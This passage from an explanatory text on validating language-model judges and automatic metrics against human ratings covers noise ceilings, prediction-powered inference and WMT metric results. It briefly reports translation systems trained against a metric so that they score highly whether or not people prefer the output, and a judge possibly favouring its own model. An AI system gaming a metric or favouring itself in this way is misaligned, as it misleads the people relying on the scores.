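Even a metric that always identified the response most people prefer would disagree with some votes, because voters disagree with one another. The highest agreement any metric can reach on a set of votes is called the noise ceiling. An agreement score is hard to interpret without a rough estimate of this ceiling.

### The noise ceiling

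Suppose 75% of voters favour the better response in every battle. A judge that always picks the majority's choice matches 75% of individual votes, and on average no metric can match more. Two random voters agree when both pick the better response or both pick the other one, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. This judge therefore agrees with a random voter more often than two random voters agree with each other.

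The agreement rate between human voters is therefore a low standard for a judge. If 75% of voters prefer the more popular response in each battle, a judge that picks the less popular response in one battle out of five still matches 65% of the votes (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25%), more than a second voter would.

In practice, voters agree more on some battles than on others. If m is the share of voters on the majority side of a battle, the ceiling is the average of m over all battles, and the rate a at which two voters match is the average of m² + (1 − m)². Suppose voters are unanimous in half the battles and evenly split in the rest. The ceiling is again 75%, but two voters now also match 75% of the time. An evaluator who knows only a can conclude that the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. If a is 62.5%, the ceiling is between 62.5% and 75%.

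A metric can reach higher agreement with a panel's majority vote than with a single vote. If each voter independently has a 75% chance of picking the better response, the majority of three voters picks it 84% of the time and the majority of five picks it 90% of the time. A judge that always picks the better response would therefore score 75%, 84% or 90% against one, three or five voters, so accuracies from studies with different panels aren't comparable. When people give ratings instead of votes, and two raters' errors are independent and equally large, the highest Pearson correlation a metric can have with either rater is the square root of the raters' correlation with each other. For example, if the raters correlate at 0.64, no metric can correlate with either of them above 0.80.

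A judge can agree with human votes more often than a human panel does and still be worse at the task. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compares language models with people at checking BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence should be grammatical. The models agreed with the majority of a separate group of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, and a panel of five people did so on 93.4%. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%. Only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a checker that approved every pair would have agreed with the majority about 94.5% of the time.

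### Uncertainty from having few systems

System-level agreement avoids most of this noise, because each system's score can average hundreds or thousands of votes. Its weakness is the small number of systems. With 12 systems, an observed Pearson correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.97.

The usual way to calculate this interval is to transform the correlation r into

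z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which here is 1.47. For n systems, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or one third for 12 systems. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.82 and 2.13, and transforming these back gives 0.67 and 0.97. With 5 systems the interval would run from 0.09 to 0.99, and with 50 from 0.83 to 0.94.

More votes on the same 12 systems would make their scores more precise but would not remove this uncertainty. The formula assumes that the systems are a random sample from a larger population and that their scores are roughly normally distributed. Real sets often contain several versions of one developer's model, which tend to have similar strengths, so 12 systems may provide less information than 12 independent ones would. An evaluator who cares only about these 12 can keep them fixed and resample the prompts instead. The resulting interval is usually narrower,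 but it doesn't apply to other systems.

Two metrics may differ reliably in their agreement with human votes even when their confidence intervals overlap, because both are tested on the same systems and so share much of the sampling error. The evaluator should therefore test the difference directly.

### The best of many metrics looks better than it is

Suppose 20 judges would each match 67% of votes in the long run, and an evaluator tests each one on 500 battles. Each judge's measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 results will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 71%, although the judge that achieved it is no better than the others.

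Testing every judge on the same 500 battles reduces the problem, because an unusually easy sample raises all the scores together. If the judges' sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. The three data analysis judges described earlier were also tested on 500 battles, and their best and worst scores were only one point apart.

The inflation can be larger at system level. If 20 metrics all have a true correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking, the highest correlation measured among them on a sample of 12 systems will typically be about 0.94, or 0.91 if their errors correlate at 0.5. Each variation in the judge's prompt, the rating scale or the tie threshold counts as another metric, so an evaluator may have tried 20 without noticing.

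The remedy is to choose the metric on one set of data and report its agreement on held-out data. If the claim is about ranking new systems, the held-out data need to include new systems as well as new prompts. Otherwise, a metric that happened to suit the original 12 systems will keep that advantage in the test.

Held-out data give an unbiased estimate of the winning metric's accuracy but don't make it more likely that the evaluator picked the right metric. Suppose one metric is truly two percentage points more accurate than another, and the two disagree on a fifth of battles. With 500 battles, the better metric scores higher only about 84% of the time. Detecting the difference at the 5% significance level with 80% probability takes about 3,900 battles.

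### Random errors and errors that favour a system

Random errors by a judge shrink the measured gap between two systems but don't favour either one. Suppose people prefer P to Q in 55% of battles, and a judge contradicts the human vote in a random 40% of battles. P's expected share of the judge's verdicts is then 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 51%, so P stays ahead on average, but its lead falls from ten points to two. For a 95% chance of ranking P first, an evaluator would need about 6,800 of the judge's verdicts, compared with about 270 human votes.

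A larger test set can therefore make up for weak agreement. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) simulated this trade-off in *Characterizing the Confidence of Large Language Model-Based Automatic Evaluation Metrics*. They found that metrics that correlate weakly with human judgement can rank systems with high confidence using hundreds of examples, and that adding modestly more examples compensates for a loss of correlation. Their confidence estimates fitted the results on RoSE, a collection of human-rated summaries.

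Adding more examples does not correct errors that favour one system. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out the worst case for responses that are either good or bad. If a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of a system's responses, its estimate of that system's success rate can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for systems whose true success rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. Guaranteeing the order of two systems that are two points apart would take more than 99% agreement on each system's responses.

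In the worst case, which can plausibly happen, a judge ranks systems in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every system is right wherever the judge is right. The systems then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. On those questions, each correct answer contradicts the judge and loses the system a point, so more accurate systems score lower.

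Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge marking answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judge gave the correct label 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, yet it preserved the models' ranking almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B was a more accurate judge, at 79%, but it ranked the ten leading models of mid-2024 in a very different order from the true one. To find out whether a judge's errors are random or favor some systems, the evaluator needs human votes on the systems being compared.

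### Prediction-powered inference

If the evaluator needs those votes anyway, they can go into the estimate itself. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small sample of human labels with a large sample of automatic scores. Let Y be the human result for one prompt, F the metric's result for it, n the number of prompts that people have labelled and N the number that only the metric has scored. The estimate of the average human result is

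Ȳ_n + λ(F̄_N − F̄_n)

The bars are averages, and the subscripts show which sample each average comes from. The term in brackets estimates how unusual the labelled prompts are, and λ sets how much to adjust for it.

Judge 2 from the previous section picked P in 45 of the 100 labelled battles, while people picked P in 55. Suppose it then picks P in 47% of 10,000 more battles. Its votes alone would still rank Q first. But it picked P slightly less often in the labelled battles, so those battles seem slightly worse for P than usual. With λ = 0.62, the estimate of P's share of human votes is 55 + 0.62 × (47 − 45) = 56.2%.

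The estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the metric is. If people label a random sample of the prompts, F̄_N and F̄_n have the same expected value because both include the metric's bias. Their difference therefore averages zero, and the estimate's expected value is the expected human result. This holds for any λ fixed in advance, but it fails if the labelled battles are not representative, for example because people skipped the hard ones.

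The variance of the estimate is

λ² Var(F) / N + Var(Y − λF) / n

A metric with large random errors makes the second term large, so using it with λ = 1 can be worse than ignoring it. The best choice is λ = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) Var(F)), which reduces the variance to

(Var(Y) / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic results. Without the metric, the variance would be Var(Y)/n. When N is much larger than n, the metric therefore removes a share ρ² of the variance. Equivalently, the evaluator can reach the original precision with a share ρ² fewer human labels.

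This changes which metric is best. The table shows all three judges from the previous section's example.

| Judge | Votes matched | Judge's result, P to Q | Correlation with votes | Human votes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 55 | 70 to 30 | 0.07 | less than 1% |
| Judge 2 | 80 | 45 to 55 | 0.62 | 38% |
| Judge whose errors cancel | 60 | 55 to 45 | 0.19 | 4% |

Judge 2 was the only judge that ranked the systems wrongly, but it is by far the most useful when combined with votes, because the correction removes its bias and its verdicts carry the most information about individual votes. Using Judge 1 with λ = 1 would increase the variance by 73%. The best λ for Judge 1 is 0.07, which gives its verdicts almost no weight.

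Arun Chaganty and colleagues proposed essentially the same correction in 2018. According to Dorner and colleagues, it improved efficiency by only about 10% with the metrics of the time.

Another approach estimates a judge's error rates on good and bad responses, then uses them to correct the share of responses it approves. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, and approves 66% of a new system's responses. The estimated share of good responses is then (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses this correction, with confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both the test data and the human-labelled data used to estimate the error rates. If the judge approves good and bad responses at nearly the same rate, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate becomes very uncertain.

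### How many labels a metric saves

The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio uses this result to rank metrics. For each pair of systems, Gao, Sicilia and Shi calculate the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on every prompt. They square the Pearson correlation between the two lists of differences, then average the squares over all pairs. A metric with a correlation of 0.6 for every pair has a ratio of 0.36, so it saves about 36% of the human labels when automatic scores are plentiful.

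Squaring gives strong correlations extra weight. A metric with correlations of 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.3 on the rest also averages 0.6, but its ratio is 0.45. Squaring also removes the sign, so a metric that consistently scores the worse response higher can have a high ratio. Such a metric would be useful for prediction-powered inference, but used on its own it would rank worse models above better ones.

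Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six translation data sets from WMT 2022 to 2024, with 11 to 17 systems and 1,098 to 1,955 source texts each. They treated the full set of human scores as the truth. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 with only metric scores, and checked how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems. Intervals from GEMBA alone, a language-model judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with the human scores raised this to about 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human scores alone. Even adding BLEU to the human scores narrowed the intervals somewhat, though much less than adding MetricX did.

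The results for MetricX also show why a large sample of automatic scores can't replace human scores. For some pairs of systems, MetricX alone identified the better system less often than the human scores did, even though it scored several times as many texts. An unbiased metric with that much more data should have done better.

In these tests, evaluating the two systems on separate texts increased the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the data set, so both systems should respond to the same prompts. In simulations with few human labels, the standard significance test too often found differences that did not exist. A permutation test was more reliable but had less power.

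The Saving Ratio distinguishes between more metrics than other system-level measures do. On the 2022 English–German data, 412 of 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly under the Saving Ratio, compared with 306 under soft pairwise accuracy and 196 under Kendall's tau. It also gave the most stable ranking of metrics when the researchers used only some of the texts. However, both tests kept the set of systems fixed, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold for new systems.

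The resulting rankings were closer to those from Pairwise Difference Pearson, an item-level measure, than to those from system-level measures. This is expected, because a correlation is unaffected by any constant advantage a metric gives to one system. Gao, Sicilia and Shi warn against using the ratio as a measure of agreement or as a replacement for the other measures. The ratio suits an evaluator who will keep collecting some human labels, but an evaluator who plans to use the metric alone needs to know about the metric's bias.

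The study is also limited to translation data. Its method assumes that a system's score is an average over prompts, so it doesn't directly apply to Bradley–Terry strengths. The analysis doesn't treat disagreement between raters as a separate source of error, and it uses the same labels to choose λ and to estimate the variance, which can make the intervals slightly too narrow.

### Ranking several systems at once

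Prediction-powered inference can also produce a range of possible ranks for each system, like the rank spread on Arena. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues estimate the probability that each system's response beats one from another system picked at random. They combine a few human votes with many verdicts from a judge to compute a joint confidence region for all these probabilities. If the region excludes a tie between two systems, one of them is clearly better. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems clearly better than it, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number clearly worse than it.

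With large enough samples, the ranges contain every system's true rank with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. This requires a stricter threshold for calling two systems clearly different. With 12 systems, two must differ by about 4.6 standard errors, compared with about 2 for a single pair chosen in advance.

Chatzi and colleagues tried this on 14,947 early Arena battles between 12 systems, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges. Rank ranges based only on a judge's verdicts were often inconsistent with the human votes. Ranges that also used some human votes were more likely to contain the true ranks.

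### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it produces.

In the theorem's set-up, each response has a true label, good or bad, and the judge also labels it good or bad. Let b be the share of the system's responses that are truly good and A the share on which the judge's label matches the true one. The theorem assumes that A is at least 0.5 and no higher than b, that people label a random sample, and that the evaluator wants an unbiased estimate of b. Under those conditions, no unbiased method has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best λ, so the possible saving depends only on ρ².

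The rest of the proof shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half. First, replace each verdict with c, the probability that the response is good given that verdict. This can't lower the correlation with the true label. The average squared error of c is then the average of c(1 − c), which we can call M, and the variance of the true label is b(1 − b), so

ρ² = 1 − M / (b(1 − b))

Now treat c as a forecast. The average probability it gives to the true label is the average of c² + (1 − c)², which equals 1 − 2M. Some algebra shows that if A is no higher than b, this average is no higher than b either. Therefore 2M is at least 1 − b, and

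ρ² ≤ 1 − 1 / (2b) ≤ 1/2

The limit on savings approaches one half only as b approaches 1. If 90% of a system's responses are good, a judge with 90% agreement can save at most 44% of the labels. If 60% are good, a judge with 60% agreement can save at most 17%. A judge may also save no labels, since one that calls every response good agrees with 90% of the labels in the first case but provides no information.

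In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the possible saving stayed below half in nearly every case, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the system it evaluated. On MMLU with ordinary right-or-wrong verdicts, the exceptions were leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared pairs of responses, some savings came close to half but none exceeded it.

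The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task itself, as when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. A judge that makes half as many errors as the system could save up to 75% of the labels. Sampling some kinds of prompt more heavily than others can also help, although the limit still applies within each kind where the judge is no more accurate than the system. The proof covers the score of one system, whereas a ranking depends on differences between systems. Some errors may cancel in those differences, so adjusting λ for each pair can improve the estimates. But the resulting comparisons may be inconsistent, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

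The condition also often fails in battles between well-matched systems. In these battles, b is the system's win rate, which may be 55%, while a judge may match 67% of votes. The noise ceiling then sets the limit. If two systems win equally often and the judge's errors are equally common in both directions, the judge's correlation with single votes is 2 × accuracy − 1.

| Single votes matched | Correlation | Human votes saved |
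|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% |
| 67% | 0.34 | 12% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% |

If voters split 75 to 25 on every battle, even the ideal judge reduces the number of human votes needed by only a quarter. Most of the uncertainty comes from which voter happens to vote on each battle, and no metric can predict that from the responses.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Accuracy and correlation have no natural pass mark for deciding whether a judge can stand in for a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, based on how well people agree with each other. The test needs at least three people who have labelled some of the same items, usually 50 to 100 in total.

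1. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate how closely the judge's label matches those of the remaining people, and how closely the absent person's label does. For categories, this is the share of matching labels. For ratings, it depends on the size of the differences.
2. Find the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the absent person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
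3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the reduced human share.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct the results for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

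Suppose the judge does better than an expert on 20 of 100 items, the expert does better on 25, and they tie on 55. The judge's share is 0.75 and the expert's is 0.80. With an allowance of 0.2, the expert's share falls to 0.60, and the judge wins with a p-value of about 0.01. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.23 and the judge doesn't win. Passing therefore means the judge is good enough given its lower cost, though it may still be less accurate than a person.

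To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average the judge's share from step 2 over all the people. A judge that always predicts the majority label scores 1 even if people disagree a lot, so this measure lacks accuracy's noise ceiling. This measure and accuracy ranked judges similarly, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.92 on tasks with categories.

Six models from 2024 took the test on ten data sets. Almost all passed on some sets, such as judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews. On MT-Bench, the set most similar to Arena battles, none passed. GPT-4o matched 68% of the majority labels there but did not beat any of the three experts. Each item had only about two expert labels, so the comparison usually relied on a single remaining expert and was very noisy. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, no judge passed at first, but two did once their prompts included four human-labeled examples.

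With an allowance of 0.2, the best judge for each data set usually passed with fewer than 100 items, while with 0.1 it typically needed 100 to 150. Disagreement among people makes passing harder, which may be a reason to improve the instructions before concluding that the judge is at fault.

The test does not account for which system wrote each response, so a judge could pass while consistently favouring one system. This is an important limitation when the goal is to rank systems. The test also cannot be run on ordinary Arena votes, because it needs several people to judge the same items.

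### How many human labels to collect

The variance formula can also help an evaluator plan a study. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts with n*, the number of items that people would have to rate if there were no judge. If the judge rates N items in total, including those that people rate, the number of human ratings needed for the same precision is

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

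Suppose n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 400 automatic ratings, the evaluator needs about 93 human ratings, and with 2,000, the evaluator needs about 65. No number of automatic ratings can reduce the human ratings needed below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60. These figures assume a very informative judge with a correlation of 0.84. For the judge that matched 67% of votes in the earlier table, the minimum would be about 177.

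Human ratings are more useful where the judge is less reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the items fall into two groups of 500, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The most efficient plan has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total, whereas sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The saving was 12.9% in the most favourable case Kim examined and barely 2% when the judge's reliability differed only moderately between groups.

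Measuring how good a judge is requires labels too. For a judge that matches about 67% of votes, estimating agreement with a margin of error of five percentage points takes about 340 votes, and two points takes about 2,100. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derive a bound on the number of labels needed to estimate agreement within a chosen margin, and find that grouping similar items and choosing from each group reduces the error. Labels are especially scarce in fields with few experts, such as old programming languages like COBOL. For work on these languages, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) developed SparseAlign, a framework for checking judges against very few human labels, in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*.

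Kim's formula needs a value for ρ² before the main study begins, which usually means running a pilot. If a pilot with 50 items gives a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval is about 0.39 to 0.75, so the judge might save between 15% and 57% of the human labels. An evaluator who plans for the pilot's estimate of 36% could end up with too few labels. Planning for a lower figure and updating it as the labels come in is safer.

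## Metric comparisons against collected human ratings

Much of the evidence about metrics comes from studies in which researchers have people rate a fixed set of responses, then run many metrics on the same responses. The prompts, systems and rating errors are the same for every metric, so the comparison is fair even if the ratings are noisy. Machine translation researchers have run such studies every year since the 2000s, and others have used the method for chatbots, summaries, code and medical advice.

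### A small example: SemScore

In *SEMSCORE*, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) compared nine metrics on 12 language models, using 252 instructions, such as suggesting blog posts or solving logic problems, each with a reference response from a human expert. People had graded GPT-3 and seven instruction-tuned versions of it from A to D in an earlier study, and Aynetdinov and Akbik added grades for GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA and Alpaca on the same scale. One expert did most of the grading and a second checked a sample. GPT-4 had the highest average grade, and the two models without instruction tuning had the lowest.

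Eight of the nine metrics already existed. The ninth, SemScore, embeds the whole response and the whole reference separately, then measures the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. BERTScore matches individual words instead. The last column below shows how many of the 66 pairs of models each metric ranked in the opposite order from people.

| Metric | Kendall's tau | Pearson | Reversed pairs |
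|---|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.970 | 4 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.944 | 5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.933 | 7 |
| BLEURT | 0.485 | 0.485 | 17 |
| DiscoScore | 0.364 | 0.583 | 21 |

SemScore had the highest tau, ahead of BERTScore by one pair of models. The two metrics produce the same ranking except that BERTScore places text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, above GPT-4. The human grades for those two models came from different studies, so SemScore's lead in tau depends on whether the two sets of graders were equally strict.

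G-Eval, one of the eight existing metrics, prompts a language model to act as a judge. Aynetdinov and Akbik used GPT-4 as the judge and left out its own responses to avoid self-evaluation. GPT-4 ranked ten of the remaining 11 models in the same order as people did, but it placed Alpaca last, while people placed it sixth. G-Eval's tau of 0.855 is slightly below SemScore's, but the two figures cover different sets of models, so they don't show which metric is better.

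With 12 systems, a metric unrelated to quality would reach a tau of about 0.45, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty. The study therefore gives good evidence that SemScore, BERTScore and ROUGE-L agree with the human ranking of these models, but it can't establish that DiscoScore does or separate first place from second.

### How one bad system inflates a correlation

The two models without instruction training scored far below most of the others, which makes a high Pearson correlation easier to reach. Mathur and colleagues described this problem in 2020, when Pearson was the standard system-level measure at WMT.

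Suppose people give five good translation systems average scores of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and a metric scores them 32, 34, 33, 30 and 31. The metric tends to score the worse systems higher, and its correlation with the human scores is −0.60. If we include a broken system with a human score of 30 and a metric score of 12, the correlation over all six systems is 0.97. The increase comes from the gap between the broken system and the others, which anyone could have seen by reading a few of that system's translations. Kendall's tau rises much less, from −0.40 to 0.07, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

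Mathur and colleagues found that the correlations used at WMT were highly sensitive to such outliers and often gave researchers false confidence in a metric. They proposed removing outliers before calculating the correlation. Their rule calculates the median distance of the systems from the median human score and multiplies it by 1.483. It then removes any system whose score is more than 2.5 times that result from the median score. In the example, the rule keeps systems between about 66 and 77 and removes the broken one.

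In 2021, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues collected 2.3 million human judgements of sentences from 4,380 translation systems. BLEU gave the higher score to the system people preferred in 74.6% of pairs, and COMET did so in 83.4%. Where people's preference was statistically significant, BLEU still scored the worse system higher in about one pair in eight, compared with one in 29 for COMET.

Kocmi et al. (2021) concluded in "To Ship or Not to Ship" that relying on BLEU alone had held back the development of better models and led to bad deployment decisions. A team that runs human tests only on new versions that raise BLEU will discard some that people would have preferred. Because nobody rates those versions, the team has no record of the mistake.

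### The yearly competition at WMT

WMT runs a translation competition and a metrics competition on the same material. Teams submit translations of a common test set, and people rate a selection of them. Other teams submit metrics that score the same translations, and the organizers compare these scores with the human ratings.

The 2024 metrics competition covered three language pairs. In 2025 the organizers expanded it to 16, from Czech–German to English–Maasai, with about 20 translation systems per pair. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics. Nine were established or deliberately limited baselines, 12 were general language models that the organizers prompted as judges, and competing teams submitted the rest.

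Raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for 14 language pairs. They marked each faulty stretch of the translation as a minor or major error, then scored the translation on a slider from 0% to 100%. The guidelines describe 0% as "broken", 33% as "flawed", 66% as "good" and 100% as "perfect". Two people rated each translation, and all raters also judged a fixed set of control items so that the organizers could check their reliability. The second set of ratings arrived too late for most of the analysis, so the main results depend on a single rating of each translation. For the other two pairs, raters also named the type of each error, and the score came from a formula instead of a slider.

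The test material was harder than ordinary text. A program selected source passages predicted to be difficult, and many were whole paragraphs. People then rated only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most. This uses raters' time well, since identical translations don't show which of two systems is better, but the results may not apply to easier text.

The organizers measured system-level agreement by soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) and item-level agreement by tie-calibrated accuracy, weighting each language pair equally. They then tested whether each pair of metrics differed significantly. They ranked the metrics from the highest score down, starting a new rank whenever a metric differed significantly from one already in the current rank. Suppose A has the highest score, B is not significantly different from A, and C is significantly below A but not B. A and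 B share rank 1 and C gets rank 2, so metrics one rank apart, like B and C, may not differ significantly.

### The 2025 results

The table shows the results for some of the metrics on the 14 language pairs with reference translations. Ranks are in brackets.

| Metric | Type | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
| TASER-Ref | judge with a reference | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
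| Claude 4 | judge | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| YiSi-1 | embedding similarity | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF | overlap of character sequences | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| BLEU | word overlap | 0.770 (6) | 0.543 (6) |
| MetricX-25 | trained on human ratings | 0.711 (9) | 0.530 (10) |
| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |
| Sentinel-cand | sees only the translation | 0.572 (16) | 0.494 (17) |
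| COMETKiwi-22 | trained, without a reference | 0.526 (18) | 0.484 (20) |
| Sentinel-src | sees only the source | 0.509 (19) | 0.193 (37) |

Judges did best at ranking systems. TASER-Ref, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, had the highest average over the two levels. It was ahead of YiSi-1 and chrF, which also ranked near the top in both columns. On the two language pairs without references, the judge GEMBA-v2 had the highest average.

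At item level, most judges did much worse, probably in good part because of ties. The source-only metric gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it gets a pair right only when people also rated the pair a tie, and its score of 0.193 is roughly the share of human ties. A metric that ordered every pair at random, without ties, would get half of the pairs people didn't tie right and score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored 0.352, presumably because it often gave competing translations the same number, and calibration can't separate identical scores.

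Ties don't explain why the trained metrics did so poorly. COMET-22 produces finely graded scores, but at both levels it did worse than chrF, which only counts shared character sequences. Trained metrics had usually led in previous years, as XCOMET and MetaMetrics did on the 2024 English–German data.

Lavie and colleagues tested several explanations. The system-level measure was not the cause, because replacing SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed the order of the metrics, though it separated them into 10 ranks instead of 20.

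The choice of translation systems mattered more. Some developers train their systems with an automatic metric, which teaches the systems to produce translations that the metric scores highly, whether or not people like them. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, mostly general language models and public translation services, COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.786. This reduced chrF's lead from 0.080 to 0.016, so most of COMET-22's deficit at system level appears to come from systems trained with metrics like it.

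References also had a large effect. Human raters put the reference translation above every system in five language pairs, but only around the middle in three others. From the first group to the second, SPA fell by 0.152 for chrF and 0.163 for YiSi-1, while it rose by 0.199 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small judge that doesn't use the reference. The groups also differ in languages, but the pattern is what one would expect if similarity-based metrics penalize translations for being better than the reference.

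Some failures were obvious to people but hard for metrics to detect. Several systems translated into standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations that the first human rater had scored below 10%. They measured this with the F1 score, which is high only when a method finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. The second human rater's F1 score was 98% for Egyptian Arabic, 78% for Bhojpuri and 86% for Serbian. The best metrics scored 84%, 67% and 74%, even with the most favourable threshold for each.

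A lead of 0.87 BLEU points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant according to BLEU, but it takes a lead of 3.0 points to have an 80% chance of a significant difference in the human ratings. For GPT-4.1, which scores translations out of 100, the two figures are 1.5 and 6.1 points. A developer could therefore announce a statistically significant gain of two BLEU points even though human raters might see no difference.

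### The 2026 results

WMT (2026) listed 21 language pairs for 2026, eight marked as priorities. Raters used a contrastive version of ESA, and the references were machine translations that people had corrected, or that a program had generated and selected. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) counts 102,060 rated items in the published ratings, from 48 translation systems and 383 raters. No rater supplied more than 3.8% of the annotations, so one person's taste has far less influence than in a study like SemScore's.

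*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces some of the official results for the eight priority pairs and adds the team's own judge, TransRubric. The item-level measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), gives more weight to large differences in quality.

| Metric | Type | System level (SPA) | Item level (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| TransRubric | judge, using Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.920 | 0.744 |
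| GPT-5.6 Sol | judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | overlap of character sequences | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| gemba-poly | judge, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| XCOMET-XXL | trained on human ratings | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | trained, without a reference | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The best judges now led at both levels. The organizers had also changed the languages, the rating method, the references and the item-level measure, so better models may not be the reason. PDP doesn't involve ties, so it removes the disadvantage that judges with coarse scores had in 2025. Other measures can change the order again, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi showed with the Saving Ratio.

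chrF again ranked systems better than COMET-22 did and was only 0.034 behind the best judge. At item level it was 0.135 behind. An evaluator who only needs a rough order of translation systems may thus get most of the benefit from a metric that costs almost nothing to run, at least where references exist.

In the Hunyuan Team's figures, gemba-poly was behind chrF at both levels, although the team wrote that all the judges clearly outperformed conventional metrics. A judge's quality depends on its underlying model and prompt, but model size isn't decisive. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, lists the official findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

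TransRubric's average over the two levels was 0.832, compared with 0.830 for the same model with the organizers' simpler prompt. The gap is too small to attribute to the rubric without a significance test. The team also used a different version of TransRubric to rank translation systems. In the WMT test, the judge was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was given no references. For its main results, the team averaged scores from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, usually with references.

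This substitution may have affected the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash supplied half the score in one metric, and in its reasoning mode it also came first on that metric, with 94.1 points, two ahead of the runner-up. On a second metric, with an unrelated judge, it came fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two metrics also use different prompts, so the difference in rank doesn't prove that the model favoured its own output, but the agreement measured at WMT can't rule that out.

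The human ranking of translation systems depends on how people rate, even with the same translations and careful raters. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares rankings from several rating protocols and scoring formulas and finds them inconsistent. A metric can therefore agree with the human ranking better than other metrics do under one protocol and worse under another, even if its scores stay the same.

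### Metrics that resemble each other more than people

A ranking of metrics shows which one agrees most with human ratings, but not whether that agreement is high or whether the best metrics all make the same mistakes. In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) examined both questions with more than 270,000 scores from nine data sets, which covered dialogue, image descriptions, summaries and translation. The metrics ranged from BLEU and ROUGE to the embedding metrics BERTScore and MoverScore.

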